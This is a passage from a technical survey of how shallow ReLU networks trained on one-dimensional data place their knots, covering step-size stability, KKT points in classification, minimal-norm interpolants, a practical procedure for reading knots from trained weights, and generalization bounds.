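Multiplying the step size by ten cuts the tallest possible tent to about a tenth of its height. The actual limits can be lower than those in the table, because the bound assumes that every neuron has the orientation that allows the higher limit, which is not always possible in a network without a skip connection. For example, two right-active neurons that compute the fit in the first row require η below 0.24.

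The second row is the overshoot to 4.8 again. Its slope change at 3.9 is −20 instead of −2, but g is smaller by the same factor. The limitation is in stability itself as well as in the bound. The neuron is active at one data point, and its gradient there, and therefore the curvature of the loss, can stay the same wherever the knot lies between 3 and 4.

The step-size bound rules out steep detours in the middle of the data, but it doesn't distinguish between interpolants that tie for the least total slope change. Between 1 and 2 the weight g is linear in t, so all the tied ways of spreading the slope change of +2 over that gap give the same sum.

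Mulayoff and colleagues prove the inequality for functions with no knots at data points. Their second theorem allows knots there, but adds a term that grows with the number of surplus neurons per data point. With 1,000 neurons, two knots and five points, this term is at least 300, so the theorem gives no useful bound for very wide networks, the most interesting case.

They also tested the idea by running gradient descent from the same starting point with several step sizes. Larger steps gave smoother functions, especially in the middle. The largest step gave a function that was flat in the centre but still bent strongly outside the data. The curvature of the loss at the end of training matched 2/η, a common pattern called the *edge of stability*. In another run, they tripled the step size when training was close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended in a different minimum with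 a smoother function.

### Noisy targets that large steps cannot fit

Real targets contain errors, and an exact fit reproduces them. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that gradient descent with an ordinary step size cannot settle on such a fit once there are enough data points. These errors are fixed in the dataset, whereas Blanc and colleagues add fresh noise during training.

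Suppose n points are evenly spaced on an interval and the targets are pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring targets differ by about σ and lie about 1/n apart, so the slopes between them are of order σn. The slope changes by about that much at a majority of the n points, so the changes add up to order σn². Qiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the weighted total of the changes has at least this order for every interpolant. In a stable solution, the weighted total can be only about 1/η. An exact fit is therefore stable only if η is at most of order 1/n², whatever the width of the network. Going from 100 to 1,000 points lowers this limit by a factor of about 100. The theorem assumes, as before, that no knot sits exactly on a data point.

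If training does not fit the data exactly, the matrix of second derivatives has an extra term, the average of the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ times the second derivatives of the network's output. This term is harmless for a reason that is easy to check. In a direction v of unit length, a neuron contributes 2·v_a·(v_w·x + v_b), which is at most √(1 + x²)·(v_a² + v_w² + v_b²). Summed over all active neurons this is at most √(1 + x²), however many neurons there are and however large their weights. Qiao and colleagues obtain

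Σ |cⱼ|·g(tⱼ) ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max·√(2L),

where L is the training loss and x_max the largest |x| in the data, or 1 if that is larger.

### Predictions inside the data range

A limit on slope changes shrinks the set of functions that training can return. On an interval where g stays above some positive constant, the weighted limit becomes an ordinary limit on the total slope change. For evenly distributed inputs and large n, the middle two thirds of the range is such an interval. Qiao and colleagues prove that the gap between training error and error on new points in this interval shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, if the targets and the learned function stay bounded. They do not assume that training reached a low loss, so the theorem also covers stable functions that fit badly.

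Their second guarantee concerns the distance to the true function, from which the targets differ by Gaussian noise. The mean squared distance on the interval is at most of order

(σ²/n)^(4/5) · (x_max/η + σ·x_max²)^(2/5),

again up to logarithms. The rate n^(−4/5) is the best that any method can achieve for functions with a bounded total slope change. Kernel methods, including networks in the kernel regime, cannot reach it. Qiao and colleagues put their limit at n^(−2/3), though the usual figure for this class of functions is n^(−3/4), which makes the advantage smaller but still real.

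This guarantee also requires that the parameters stay bounded, that the true function's total slope change be within what the step size permits, and that the network fit the noisy targets on the interval at least as closely as the true function does. No theorem shows that gradient descent reaches such a fit, and Qiao and colleagues check this by experiment. Too large a step can prevent it, because no stable function can then bend enough to follow the true function.

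Qiao and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons, without weight decay, on noisy samples of a tent function with slopes 2 and −2 and its peak at zero. They used 30 evenly spaced inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and added noise with σ = 0.5 to the labels. With step size η = 0.4 the network learned a simple function with few pieces, while with η = 0.01 it followed the noise much more closely. The error against the true function was high for very small and very large step sizes and lowest in between.

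The inequality explains the contrast because it limits the weighted total of an exact fit to at most 1/η − ½. Connecting the 30 noisy data points with straight lines gives a total of roughly 14 for typical noise, which is above the limit of 2 at η = 0.4 but below the limit of 99.5 at η = 0.01.

With large steps, most of the knots ended up outside the data range, so their neurons were zero or linear on the data. Many other neurons had become identical on the data but still differed elsewhere, and one had its knot below −800. A fit with few visible knots therefore does not necessarily mean that the neurons gathered at a few places inside the data. The theorems require that no knot lie exactly on a data point, and none did, even at η = 0.01. In the training runs with small initial weights, by contrast, knots did collect at data points.

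The theory is less favourable for several inputs than for one, as the title of *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) indicates.

### When the loss itself becomes flat

These results depend on the squared loss, whose curvature with respect to the output is the same for every prediction. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) with labels y = ±1, the usual choice for classification. Its curvature at a prediction of size γ is e^(−γ)/(1 + e^(−γ))². This falls from 0.25 at γ = 0 to about 0.00005 at γ = 10, so the loss is almost flat at very confident predictions.

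This removes the protection against fitting noise. For n evenly spaced points with any labels, Qiao and Wang construct a network whose output at each point is +γ or −γ, matching the label. The largest curvature of the loss at this network is at most of order (n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ), which goes to zero as γ grows. So for every step size, some stable solutions fit every wrong label.

If enough training points have predictions between −γ and γ, where the network is unsure, stability still limits the weighted total slope change between the outermost of these points, but not beyond them. If the network's error also shrinks, however slowly, as the number of training points n grows, and the network fits the labels at least as well as the true function does, then its excess loss in the uncertain region falls at the near-optimal rate n^(−2/5).

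Qiao and Wang trained networks of 400 neurons on 80, 160 and 400 points between −2 and 2, with step sizes from 0.01 to 1. Larger steps again gave simpler functions. Gradient descent with a constant step did not reach the flat solutions that fit every label exactly, particularly with many data points, even though those solutions are stable.

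## Where the knots go when the network separates two classes

In binary classification, each training point x has a label y of +1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output f(x) is the predicted label. At a point labelled +1, an output of 3 is as good as an output of 1. The *margin* at a point is y·f(x), and a network fits the data when its margin is at least 1 at every training point. The choice of 1 only sets the scale of the output. Without a skip connection, multiplying every parameter by √c multiplies the output by c, so any network with positive margins can be scaled until they are all at least 1.

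An inequality leaves the function much more freedom than an exact target does. The places where the labels change constrain the function. A *label switch* is a pair of neighbouring inputs with different labels, and a *same-label segment* is a run of neighbouring inputs that share a label and cannot be extended. A dataset with r switches has r + 1 segments. The r − 1 segments with a switch on both sides are called *intermediate*.

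### What training approaches without a penalty

The logistic loss is positive at every finite output, so the network can always lower it by growing. Once gradient flow has put every training point on the correct side, the loss goes to zero and the weights go to infinity, but their proportions settle. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that these proportions approach a stationary point of the problem

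minimise ½ Σ (aⱼ² + wⱼ² + bⱼ²) subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

The biases count here even though nobody added a penalty. (A common statement of the theorem asks for a loss below 1/n. For the logistic loss it should be (log 2)/n, since a point with output zero already costs log 2.)

A stationary point, or *KKT point* after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, is a network that fits the data and has multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, equal to zero wherever the margin exceeds 1, such that every neuron satisfies

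w = a · Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and b = a · Σ λᵢyᵢ,

with the sums over its active points, and a matching equation for a. If some small change to the parameters lowers the sum of squares without lowering any margin that equals 1, the network is not a KKT point.

Two right-active neurons with knots inside the same gap are active on the same data points, so by these equations their vectors (w, b) point in the same direction and their knots coincide. The same holds for two left-active neurons. A KKT point therefore has at most two distinct knots strictly inside any gap, however wide the network is.

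Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, show that a constant bounds the number of knots within each same-label segment. A KKT point therefore has at most 32r + 67 linear pieces, where r is the number of label switches or any upper bound on it. For three switches the limit is 163 pieces, however large the dataset is. Fitting the data takes on the order of r pieces, so the bound is optimal up to a constant factor. Safran and colleagues say they preferred a simple proof to a tight constant.

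They also give conditions under which gradient flow gets every point right in the first place. The labels are the signs of a target network with r neurons, so there are at most r switches. The inputs come from a distribution with bounded density on an interval [−R, R], with R at least 1, and ρ is the length of the shortest stretch on which the label stays the same. The trained network needs at least

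6144 · R⁴ · log(48r/p) / ρ

neurons, where p is the allowed probability of failure. With R = 1, ρ = 0.5, r = 3 and p = 0.1, that comes to about 89,000. The number does not grow with the dataset, and when the stretches are about equally long it grows only slightly faster than r. Some excess width is unavoidable: with fewer than about 1.3r neurons, there are targets on which training fails with probability at least one quarter, however much data it has.

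The theorem also requires very large hidden weights at the start, with a standard deviation that grows like n², and tiny output weights. This keeps the network in the kernel regime while it learns to classify the training points, and the knots move later. As a neuron's weights grow without limit, its fixed difference a² − w² − b² becomes negligible relative to them, and the neuron behaves like a balanced one. Training can therefore begin in the kernel regime and end in the adaptive one. These results are for gradient flow, and Safran and colleagues leave finite steps for later work.

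A KKT point need not have the smallest possible norm. In one example, the inputs −4 and 4 both have label +1. Training starts with one neuron that outputs the constant 1 and one that is zero, and the direction of the parameters never changes. When the margins are 1, the squared parameters of this network sum to 2, but the function |x|/4 has the same margins with a sum of only 1. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), who study noisy labels in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, give the same warning about two-layer networks.

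### The functions with the smallest norm

Drabik and colleagues describe the minimisers exactly, with and without a penalty on the biases and with and without a skip connection. If the penalty covers only the weights, it is the total slope change, and a short argument gives its minimum.

Suppose the labels switch from −1 to +1 across a gap of length d. The function climbs from −1 or lower to +1 or higher, so its slope is at least 2/d somewhere in the gap. At the next switch, across a gap of length d′, the function falls, so its slope is at most −2/d′ somewhere. Between the two switches, the slope therefore changes by at least 2/d + 2/d′. Adding these amounts over all segments between switches gives the minimum total change in slope.

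To reach the minimum, the slope can never exceed 2/d in size at a switch of length d, and between switches it can only move in one direction. The minimisers are therefore exactly the functions with two properties:

- At every switch, the function passes through both points, with outputs of exactly −1 and +1.
- Every knot lies in an intermediate segment. The slope decreases at knots in a segment labelled +1 and increases at knots in a segment labelled −1.

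In a segment labelled +1, such a function is a concave arch that starts and ends at height 1. The points in between therefore have margins of at least 1 and add no constraint. The function may run flat along height 1, with a knot at each end of the segment, or it may continue along the line from the left switch until it meets the line from the right switch, and bend once there. Every concave curve between these two has the same total change in slope.

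Penalising the biases removes the tie between solutions, as in regression. The minimiser then has exactly one knot in each intermediate segment, where the two lines meet, for a total of r − 1 knots, the fewest possible.

In classification, merging two knots on either side of a data point pushes the function further from zero at that point, which only raises the margin, whereas in regression it would move the fit off its target. Boursier and Flammarion used this difference to show that minimisers with a skip connection are among the sparsest classifiers, and they conjectured that the minimiser is unique. Drabik and colleagues proved the conjecture and extended it to networks without a skip connection.

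Their theorem assumes that there are at least three switches, that all inputs in the first two segments are negative, and that all inputs in the last two are positive. With three switches, a minimiser can omit the skip connection without increasing the penalty. The sign condition matters only when the penalty includes the biases, in which case it rules out knots before the first switch and after the last. Shifting the inputs can satisfy this condition, but it also changes the penalty.

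### Four points and two bad stationary points

For the points (−2, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), the label switches three times, across gaps of length 1, 2 and 1, so the slopes in those gaps are −2, 1 and −2. Each of the two middle runs of same-class points contains only one point, which forces the knots to −1 and 1. The slope changes by +3 and −3 there, a total absolute change of 6.

A network without a skip connection can compute this function at cost 6, but Drabik and colleagues show that it also has KKT points at 7 and 11. The difference lies in the orientation of the neurons. Suppose the neuron at −1 is right-active and the one at 1 is left-active, so both face inwards:

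3·max(0, x + 1) − 3·max(0, 1 − x).

This has slopes 3, 6 and 3, so the line −5x is missing. Two more neurons, with knots at or beyond the outermost inputs, can add this line over the data, which raises the penalty by 5. If the first two neurons face outwards instead, the slopes are −3, 0 and −3, and the missing line is x, which raises the penalty by 1.

| orientation of the neurons at −1 and 1 | slopes they give | missing line | total cost |
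|---|---|---|---|
| both inwards | 3, 6, 3 | −5x | 11 |
| both outwards | −3, 0, −3 | x | 7 |
| one sixth of each slope change inwards, five sixths outwards | −2, 1, −2 | none | 6 |

All three networks compute the same function between −2 and 2. The objective value is 11 no matter where the outer knots lie beyond the data, so these KKT points form a plateau.

With a skip connection, the KKT points with cost 11 are no longer KKT points. The skip connection adds two unpenalized parameters, so a KKT point must satisfy both Σ λᵢyᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ = 0. At the points with cost 11, the multipliers are 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 2, so the first sum is 0 but the second is −1. The network can therefore lower its cost by shifting the line −5x from the outer neurons to the skip connection.

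The general proof uses the same freedom: the skip connection absorbs the effect of reversing a neuron, so Drabik and colleagues can choose each neuron's orientation. For every defect, such as a knot beyond the outer switches or a bend in the wrong direction, they construct a small change of parameters that lowers the norm without lowering any margin equal to 1. A KKT point has no such defects, so its function is one of the minimisers. Two further conditions, balanced neurons and no opposing slope changes at one knot, ensure that its parameters have the smallest norm that can represent that function. Every KKT point is therefore a global minimum over networks of all widths.

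When the norm includes the biases, bad KKT points also exist without a skip connection. In an example with eight points, two neurons of opposite orientation put knots at −½ and ½ in the same segment, each with a slope change of −2. Together they contribute 2√5 ≈ 4.47 to the objective, while a single knot at 0 would contribute 4 and leave the network with five knots instead of six.

This second example is the relevant one for training without weight decay, because the theorem about the limit of gradient flow applies only to networks whose output scales with their parameters, and a skip connection breaks that property. The guarantees of global optimality and of reaching a KKT point therefore apply to different networks. It is largely unknown when training converges to the optimal solutions, according to Liang and colleagues.

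### Logistic loss with a little weight decay

Explicit weight decay narrows this gap, because the penalised loss has minimisers of finite size. Drabik and colleagues cover it when the biases don't count and λ is at most

d_min / (24(r − 1) · n · log n),

where d_min is the length of the shortest gap at a switch. For the four points this is about 0.0038. With a penalty on the biases they divide the limit by √(1 + x_max²), which lowers it to about 0.0017. If the network has a skip connection, every stationary point of the penalised loss that classifies all the data correctly is a global minimum.

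The minimisers differ from those above in their heights at the switches, which are no longer exactly ±1. For the four points without a penalty on the biases, symmetry leaves two unknowns, the height u at the outer points and v at the inner ones. The total slope change is 2u + 4v, and the penalised loss is lowest at

eᵘ = 1/(4λ) − 1 and eᵛ = 1/(8λ) − 1.

At λ = 0.001 this gives u ≈ 5.52 and v ≈ 4.82. The knots stay at −1 and 1, but the outer margins are 14% larger than the inner ones. This excess falls to zero slowly as λ shrinks and is still 6% at λ = 10⁻⁶.

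When the biases are free, weight decay also partly breaks the tie between functions. The logistic loss falls as the margin grows at any point, including points in the middle of a segment. If two knots in a segment have a data point between them, moving the piece between the knots away from zero lowers the loss without increasing the norm. At a minimum of the regularised loss, all the knots of a segment therefore lie between the same two neighbouring inputs. A function that runs flat along height 1 past three or more points has the smallest norm, but no sequence of minimisers approaches it as λ goes to zero. With dense data the knots of a segment end up close together, although their number isn't determined.

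Drabik and colleagues tested these predictions in 6,000 training runs, using 60 random seeds for each of 100 settings. They drew between 4 and 12 class boundaries at random, labelled 4 to 36 inputs accordingly, and trained networks of 4 to 60 neurons for 20 million full-batch steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. They computed the lowest possible loss separately by solving a convex problem. With a skip connection, training reached that minimum or came close. Without one, the best runs reached it, but the average run typically stayed well above it. With a penalty on the biases, the number of distinct knots was at or near r − 1, especially with a skip connection. Without the penalty, there were usually more.

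These comparisons include only runs that classified every training point correctly. Failures were common only in the narrowest networks, which had one neuron per class boundary. The results are plotted without exact values. All the runs used weight decay, so they don't show where unpenalised gradient flow ends up. Drabik and colleagues call that the natural next experiment, and warn that convergence in direction can be extremely slow.

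### Recovering training inputs from the function

Because KKT points depend only on inputs with a margin of exactly 1, the trained function reveals something about where those inputs were. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) uses this to prove that a privacy attack works. Among three consecutive knots, two belong to neurons of the same orientation. If no training input with margin 1 lay between those two knots, the KKT equations would make them coincide. So such an input must lie between them, and the only candidates for its location are the few places there where the function takes the margin value. The case where the function stays flat at that value needs a separate argument.

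Someone who knows the parameters and the margin value can list a finite set of candidate training inputs, at least a quarter of which are in the training set. This lower bound depends on neither the network's width nor the size of the dataset. The theorem assumes that the network is a local optimum, not just a KKT point, and that one neuron is active on all the data.

Drabik and colleagues strengthen the result for global minimisers, and for every KKT point of a network with a skip connection. In these cases, every point where the function equals ±1 without being constant nearby is a training input, so these inputs can be found from the function alone. On the four points, this rule recovers −2, −1, 1 and 2. At the stationary point of cost 11 with outer knots at −2 and 2, the function turns back outside the data and reaches ±1 again at −6 and 6, so the rule wrongly identifies those two points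 as training inputs.

The method finds only the inputs at the ends of segments, next to a switch. Inputs in the middle of a segment can move or be removed without changing the set of minimisers. If training stops near a KKT point rather than at one, Smorodinsky and colleagues replace each candidate with a short interval, which widens with the distance from the KKT point.

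## Reading the knots out of a trained network

The predictions so far are about knots, but training returns weights and biases. The knots' positions and slope changes have to be computed from these, because on a plot of the function, a corner made by one neuron looks the same as a tight bend made by fifty.

### The procedure

1. Save the initial parameters, then train. For every neuron, record the position −b/w, the slope change a·|w| and the sign of w, which gives the orientation. If the network divides its output by N or √N, divide the slope changes by the same number.
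2. Drop the smallest slope changes, as long as together they make up less than a stated fraction, say 0.1%, of the absolute total.
3. Merge knots that lie within a stated tolerance of each other. The merged knot gets the sum of their slope changes, at their average position weighted by slope change. Then drop merged knots whose sum is negligible.
4. Mark each remaining knot as lying on a data point, inside a gap or outside the data. Compare its sign with the curvature signs, computed from the network's fitted values, since weight decay pulls these away from the targets.
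5. Repeat with both thresholds ten times larger and smaller, with two and four times as many neurons, and with ten times as much training.

Step 2 limits the sum of the dropped slope changes because a wide network can split a real bend across many neurons. If 1,000 neurons each supply a slope change of 0.004, a cut-off of 0.005 per neuron would delete the whole function. Dropping slope changes that add up to S, inside a data range of length ℓ, moves the function by at most Sℓ/4, once a straight line is added to correct for the drop. Merging same-sign knots that lie within a distance r of one another and have total slope change S moves it by at most Sr/4. For S = 2 and r = 0.05, the merging bound is 0.025.

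The tolerance should limit the width of a whole group of knots. If it limited only the gap between neighbours, a tolerance of 0.01 would merge 1,000 knots spaced evenly between 0 and 4 into one, because neighbouring knots would be 0.004 apart.

Here is an invented network of seven neurons, with the skip connection 5.2 − 2.001x, that fits the five points exactly.

| a | w | b | knot | slope change | what happens to it |
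|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.495 | 1.495 | +1 | merges with the next |
| 0.5 | 2 | −3.01 | 1.505 | +1 | gives a knot at 1.5 of +2 |
| −1 | −2 | 6 | 3 | −2 | stays, on a data point |
| 0.7 | 1 | −2.2 | 2.2 | +0.7 | cancels with the next |
| −0.35 | 2 | −4.4 | 2.2 | −0.7 | leaves nothing |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.5 | +0.000002 | negligible |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 8 | −800 | +0.001 | outside the data |

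The effective knots are at 1.5 and 3, matching the two-knot interpolant. Any tolerance between about 0.01 and 0.69 gives the same knots, and this stability is the main sign that a knot count is real. The last neuron adds almost no slope change, so it can be left off the list of knots, but deleting it from the network would lower every prediction by 0.8.

### How each failure shows

If the knots never moved, their final positions match the saved initial ones, and the number of knots grows with the width and changes with every tolerance. On the five points, the fitted value at x = 3.5 also helps identify this case, since it is about 3.22 for the natural cubic spline and exactly 3 for every interpolant with the least total slope change. If there are many knots between 1 and 2, all with positive slope changes adding up to 2, the fit is instead one of the tied solutions when training leaves the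 biases unpenalised.

Neurons that have collapsed towards zero still have a knot position, −b/w, but it is the ratio of two tiny numbers and can be anywhere. A plot of the positions alone can therefore make it look as if the knots never moved. Plotting each knot at a height equal to its slope change avoids this.

A group contains cancelling neurons when the absolute values of its slope changes add up to more than the absolute value of their sum. In the table, the absolute slope changes total 5.4 across the network's neurons but only 4 in the function it computes. Weight decay penalizes cancelling neurons, so if they persist, training is unfinished or did not use weight decay. However, a network without a skip connection can need them to build a straight line.

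Knots outside the data need a separate count, because two networks can agree on the data and disagree beyond it.

Groups of knots narrow as training continues, so stopping too early leaves them wide. The time needed depends on the penalty as well as the loss. Liang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, which multiplies an inactive neuron's parameters by 1 − 0.00002 at each update. Their neurons started at a size of about 0.001, and they counted a neuron only if the vector of its hidden weights and bias was longer than 10⁻⁸. An inactive neuron needs about 580,000 updates to fall below that length. They trained for two million updates, and a count after 200,000 would have included inactive neurons that contribute nothing.

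### Why wide networks settle slowly

Training is slow partly because of how ReLU neurons divide up a function. *Equidistribution-based training of Free Knot Splines and ReLU Neural Networks* (Appella, Arridge and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing the same piecewise linear function with N fixed, evenly spaced knots. One uses the slope changes, as a ReLU network does, and the other uses the heights at the knots, with a tent-shaped function for each.

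The number of steps gradient descent needs grows in proportion to the *condition number*, the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. The step must be small enough for the most curved direction, so progress along the flattest one is slow. With heights, the condition number stays below 3 for any N. With slope changes, it grows like N⁴. For the squared error on the whole interval, it is about N⁴/2, or 8 million for 64 knots.

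Two small adjustments to the slope changes at 64 knots between 0 and 1 show why. Adding δ to all of them moves the middle of the function by almost 8δ, while adding δ, −2δ and δ at three neighbouring knots produces a tent only 0.016δ high. The loss therefore depends strongly on the total bending in a region and hardly at all on which of several neighbouring knots supplies it. As a result, training fits the broad shape first, and a sharp corner starts out as a rounded bend spread over several knots.

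Representing x(1 − x) on this grid also requires uneven slope changes, about 1 from the neuron with its knot at 0 and about −0.03 from each of the others.

In practice, Appella and colleagues found that standard training often gave poor fits, and that at moderate to large widths it was slow even when it worked. Moving the knots as well does not remove the difficulty, since shifting a knot slightly barely changes the loss. Their remedy is to place the knots first, using a separate loss that equalises

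(kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ) · |u″|^(2/5)

across the gaps between knots, where kᵢ are the knots and u is the target function. This puts more knots where the target bends more. They then train the heights and recover the slope changes from them. The mean squared error falls like 1/N⁴, which is the rate that well-placed knots can achieve.

This analysis covers approximating a known function everywhere, which takes many knots. Five data points leave at most five sensitive directions, so the N⁴ growth does not apply to fitting them. Training can still be slow to settle on one of the interpolants, because merging the knots at 1 and 2 lowers the penalty that includes biases by only 0.5%. A network can therefore fit the data early, while its knots are still far from their final positions.

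### Lowering the noise without weight decay

Shevchenko and colleagues trained 500 neurons on one-dimensional data, with one example per update, a step size of 1, no weight decay and about 50,000 passes through the data. They varied the temperature, which is the level of Gaussian noise in the updates. At a temperature of 0.005, the learned function was smooth. At 0.0001, it had sharp corners, except for one rounder bend between x = 4 and x = 5. Without noise, it was piecewise linear, and some of its knots were away from the data points.

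In the width check from step 5, networks of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 neurons gave plots that looked identical. Different random starts and different orders of the examples did not change the shape either. These repeats did not vary the initial scale, which did change the result in the experiments on the kernel and adaptive regimes. The 1,000-neuron run without noise or weight decay, which returned two knots where one would have been enough, used the same set-up.

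Their theorem gives the limit of three knots per gap mentioned earlier, which applies to very wide networks with weight decay on all parameters and vanishing noise. If a gap has three knots, two of them lie on the data points. The temperature runs follow the predicted trend, but the theorem does not cover them because they have no weight decay. Without weight decay, only noise moves a neuron that is inactive at every data point. Such a neuron wanders indefinitely, so the distribution of neurons never settles, whereas the proof analyses the distribution that training settles into.

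The run with zero noise is outside the theorem for another reason. The proof lets training converge at a fixed positive temperature and then lowers the temperature, and those limits cannot simply be swapped. Shevchenko and colleagues say that a direct proof without noise appears difficult. The theorem also gives little information about a network of 500 neurons, because the known bound on its distance from the infinite-width limit grows exponentially with training time. The evidence that the plots settle so quickly is empirical.

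On a second dataset they varied the temperature and the weight decay. Less noise again gave straighter pieces. With weight decay, the network no longer fitted the targets and its knots moved. These runs are closer to the setting of the theorem, which allows any fixed positive amount of weight decay.

### One knot or two

The merging tolerance matters a great deal for a dataset with only two points, (−10, 2) and (10, 2). A constant function fits both points, but Shevchenko and colleagues prove that no function that is straight between them minimises their objective when weight decay includes the biases and is not too large. They compare the constant function with a V whose corner is at 0, and their 500-neuron network approached this V when trained without noise or weight decay.

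The V is not quite the cheapest interpolant. A neuron that has to produce a given output at x₁ and nothing at −x₁ needs the smallest parameters when the vector (w, b) points along (x₁, 1). Its knot is then at −1/x₁, here −0.1, and the mirror-image neuron has its knot at 0.1. The result is a V with a flat bottom of width 0.2 and height 0.04. Its penalty is 0.398, compared with 0.4 for the V and 2 for the constant. (Shevchenko and colleagues print half the correct value for the V, but their comparison with straight functions still holds.)

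Liang and colleagues prove that, for two opposite inputs of size at least 1 with equal targets, knots can lie only at these places as the noise goes to zero, with positive weight decay. If the inputs are smaller than 1 in size, there are no knots. With opposite targets, the knots can lie only at the data points when the inputs are smaller than 1 in size, and only at ±1/x₁ otherwise. They trained 1,000 neurons on such a two-point dataset for a million updates, with weight decay 0.01 and no noise, and the knots appeared at the predicted locations.

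For the points at ±10, a merging tolerance above 0.2 would give one knot at 0, and a smaller one would give two. The difference is almost invisible on a plot 20 units wide. Because the original run had no weight decay, neither result determines which count is right for it.

### Weight decay and the alignment of neurons

The clearest measurement of alignment comes from a network with two inputs, as most of the evidence in one dimension consists of plots. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine points, with the settings above and no noise. They scaled each neuron's vector of hidden weights and bias to length 1 and grouped the results with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that joins points through chains of close neighbours. The widest group spanned 0.00079 radians, or about 0.045 degrees, so chaining had not joined distinct directions.

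For a single input, an angle δ corresponds to a distance of about δ·(1 + t²) between knots near position t. An angle of 0.0008 is a distance of 0.0008 at t = 0 and 0.008 at t = 3, and at that tolerance knots at 500 and 800 would count as one direction. Neurons with the same knot and opposite orientations point in opposite directions, so they count as two directions but one knot. Both effects can make the number of directions differ from the number of knots.

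The alignment agrees with a theorem by Liang and colleagues on very wide networks trained with weight decay and vanishing noise, which allows at most 73 directions for nine points with two inputs. The run had no noise and a finite width, so it tests whether the conclusion holds outside the limit. Neurons that contribute almost nothing gathered near zero, as the decay calculation above predicts.

They also varied the weight decay and the noise separately. Without noise, the function consisted of flat pieces at every strength of weight decay, and stronger decay made it less steep. With weight decay, more noise made the function smoother. Both trends agree with the theorem, which also bounds the slope, though too loosely to predict how steep a network will be. For the five points at a weight decay of 0.01, the bound allows slopes up to 766, while connecting the dots needs a slope of at most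 2.

### With and without a penalty on the biases

Boursier and Flammarion trained a network of 200 neurons with weight decay 0.001, once with the biases in the penalty and once without. The initial parameters were Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.27, and there was no skip connection. When the biases were penalised, the learned function had two knots, the fewest that could fit the data. When the biases were not penalised, the neurons' knots were scattered. This network's function was almost smooth near x = −0.5, where the other network had a corner, and it had an extra knot at 0.

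Their plots show each neuron at its position t = −b/w with a height equal to its output weight a, not its slope change. With penalised biases, the slope change of a balanced neuron has size a²/√(1 + t²). A neuron with a = 1 therefore changes the slope by 1 at t = 0 but by only 0.32 at t = 3.

Their theorem that penalising biases selects a single interpolant assumes an unpenalised skip connection and an exact fit. The main experiment has neither, so it extends the result rather than confirming it. They repeated the comparison with a skip connection, which is closer to the theorem's setting, and got similar results. When biases are unpenalised, multiple interpolants tie for the lowest penalty, which is consistent with the scattered knots.

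When the initial weights were small, both penalties gave few knots. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to implicit bias, since gradient descent updates weights and biases in the same way whether or not the penalty includes the biases. Early alignment can also gather the neurons at a few knots before the penalty has much effect. Comparing the penalties therefore requires initial weights large enough to prevent early alignment and enough training for the penalty to move the knots.

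## Judging whether few knots means good predictions

Knowing where a network's knots fall does not tell us how accurate it is between its training inputs. The usual argument connecting the two is that if training returns only functions with few pieces, or with a small total slope change, then it chooses from a small class of functions, however many neurons the network has. A function from a small class is unlikely to fit many training points by luck, so a good fit should carry over to new inputs. This argument works for total slope change. For the number of knots, it works in classification but fails in regression, and on noisy targets the interpolant with the fewest knots can predict far worse than one with more.

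### How small the class is

A function with a small total slope change can be approximated closely by one with few knots. Suppose the function has total slope change C on an interval of length ℓ. We cut the interval into pieces and replace the function on each piece with the straight line between its endpoints. On a piece of length ℓᵢ with total slope change vᵢ, the line differs from the function by at most ℓᵢvᵢ/4. If we place the cuts so that this bound is about ε on every piece, we need no more than about ½√(ℓC/ε) pieces. For the five points, with ℓ = 4 and C = 4, about twenty pieces reproduce any of the tied interpolants to within 0.01, including the one with a parabola between 1 and 2.

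A few numbers describe each piece. If the values are bounded, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to come within ε of every member of the class grows only like ε^(−1/2), and the width of the network does not appear. Qiao and colleagues derive their n^(−2/5) rate from this count. For one fixed function, the training error and the error on new points differ by about 1/√n. For N functions at once, the largest difference is about √(log N / n). Adding the approximation error gives

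ε + ε^(−1/4) · n^(−1/2),

which is smallest when ε is about n^(−2/5).

A function with few knots can still have an enormous total slope change and predict badly. Suppose we draw 100 inputs at random from [0, 1] and the true function is zero. A function that is zero except for a tent of height 1,000 and width 0.0001 has only three knots. With probability about 99%, none of the inputs falls under the tent, so the function fits the data perfectly. Its mean squared error on new inputs is 1,000² · 0.0001/3 ≈ 33, and this error grows without limit as the tent gets taller. The total slope change is 80 million, so any reasonable limit on that quantity rules the tent out, whereas any limit of three or more knots allows it.

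In classification, only the sign of the output matters, so the same tent could change the predicted label on at most 0.01% of inputs. Counting knots is more informative there, because a function with K knots can change sign at most K + 1 times.

### Exact targets

Suppose the targets are exact values of an L-Lipschitz function f\*, meaning its slope never exceeds L in size. Hanin proves that every interpolant with the least total slope change is then also L-Lipschitz. The segment joining two neighbouring data points has the average slope of f\* between them, which is at most L in size. Within each gap, the interpolant's slope stays within the range of the slopes of that gap's segment and the neighbouring segments, so it is also at most L in size.

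The error bound follows in one step. Let x be a new input and x′ the nearest training input. The interpolant f and the target f\* agree at x′, and each changes by at most L·|x − x′| on the way to x, so

|f(x) − f\*(x)| ≤ 2L·|x − x′|.

With m inputs at 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, the error is at most 2L/m everywhere on [0, 1]. For inputs drawn at random, the largest gap between neighboring inputs is about log(m)/m, so the bound grows by a factor of order log m.

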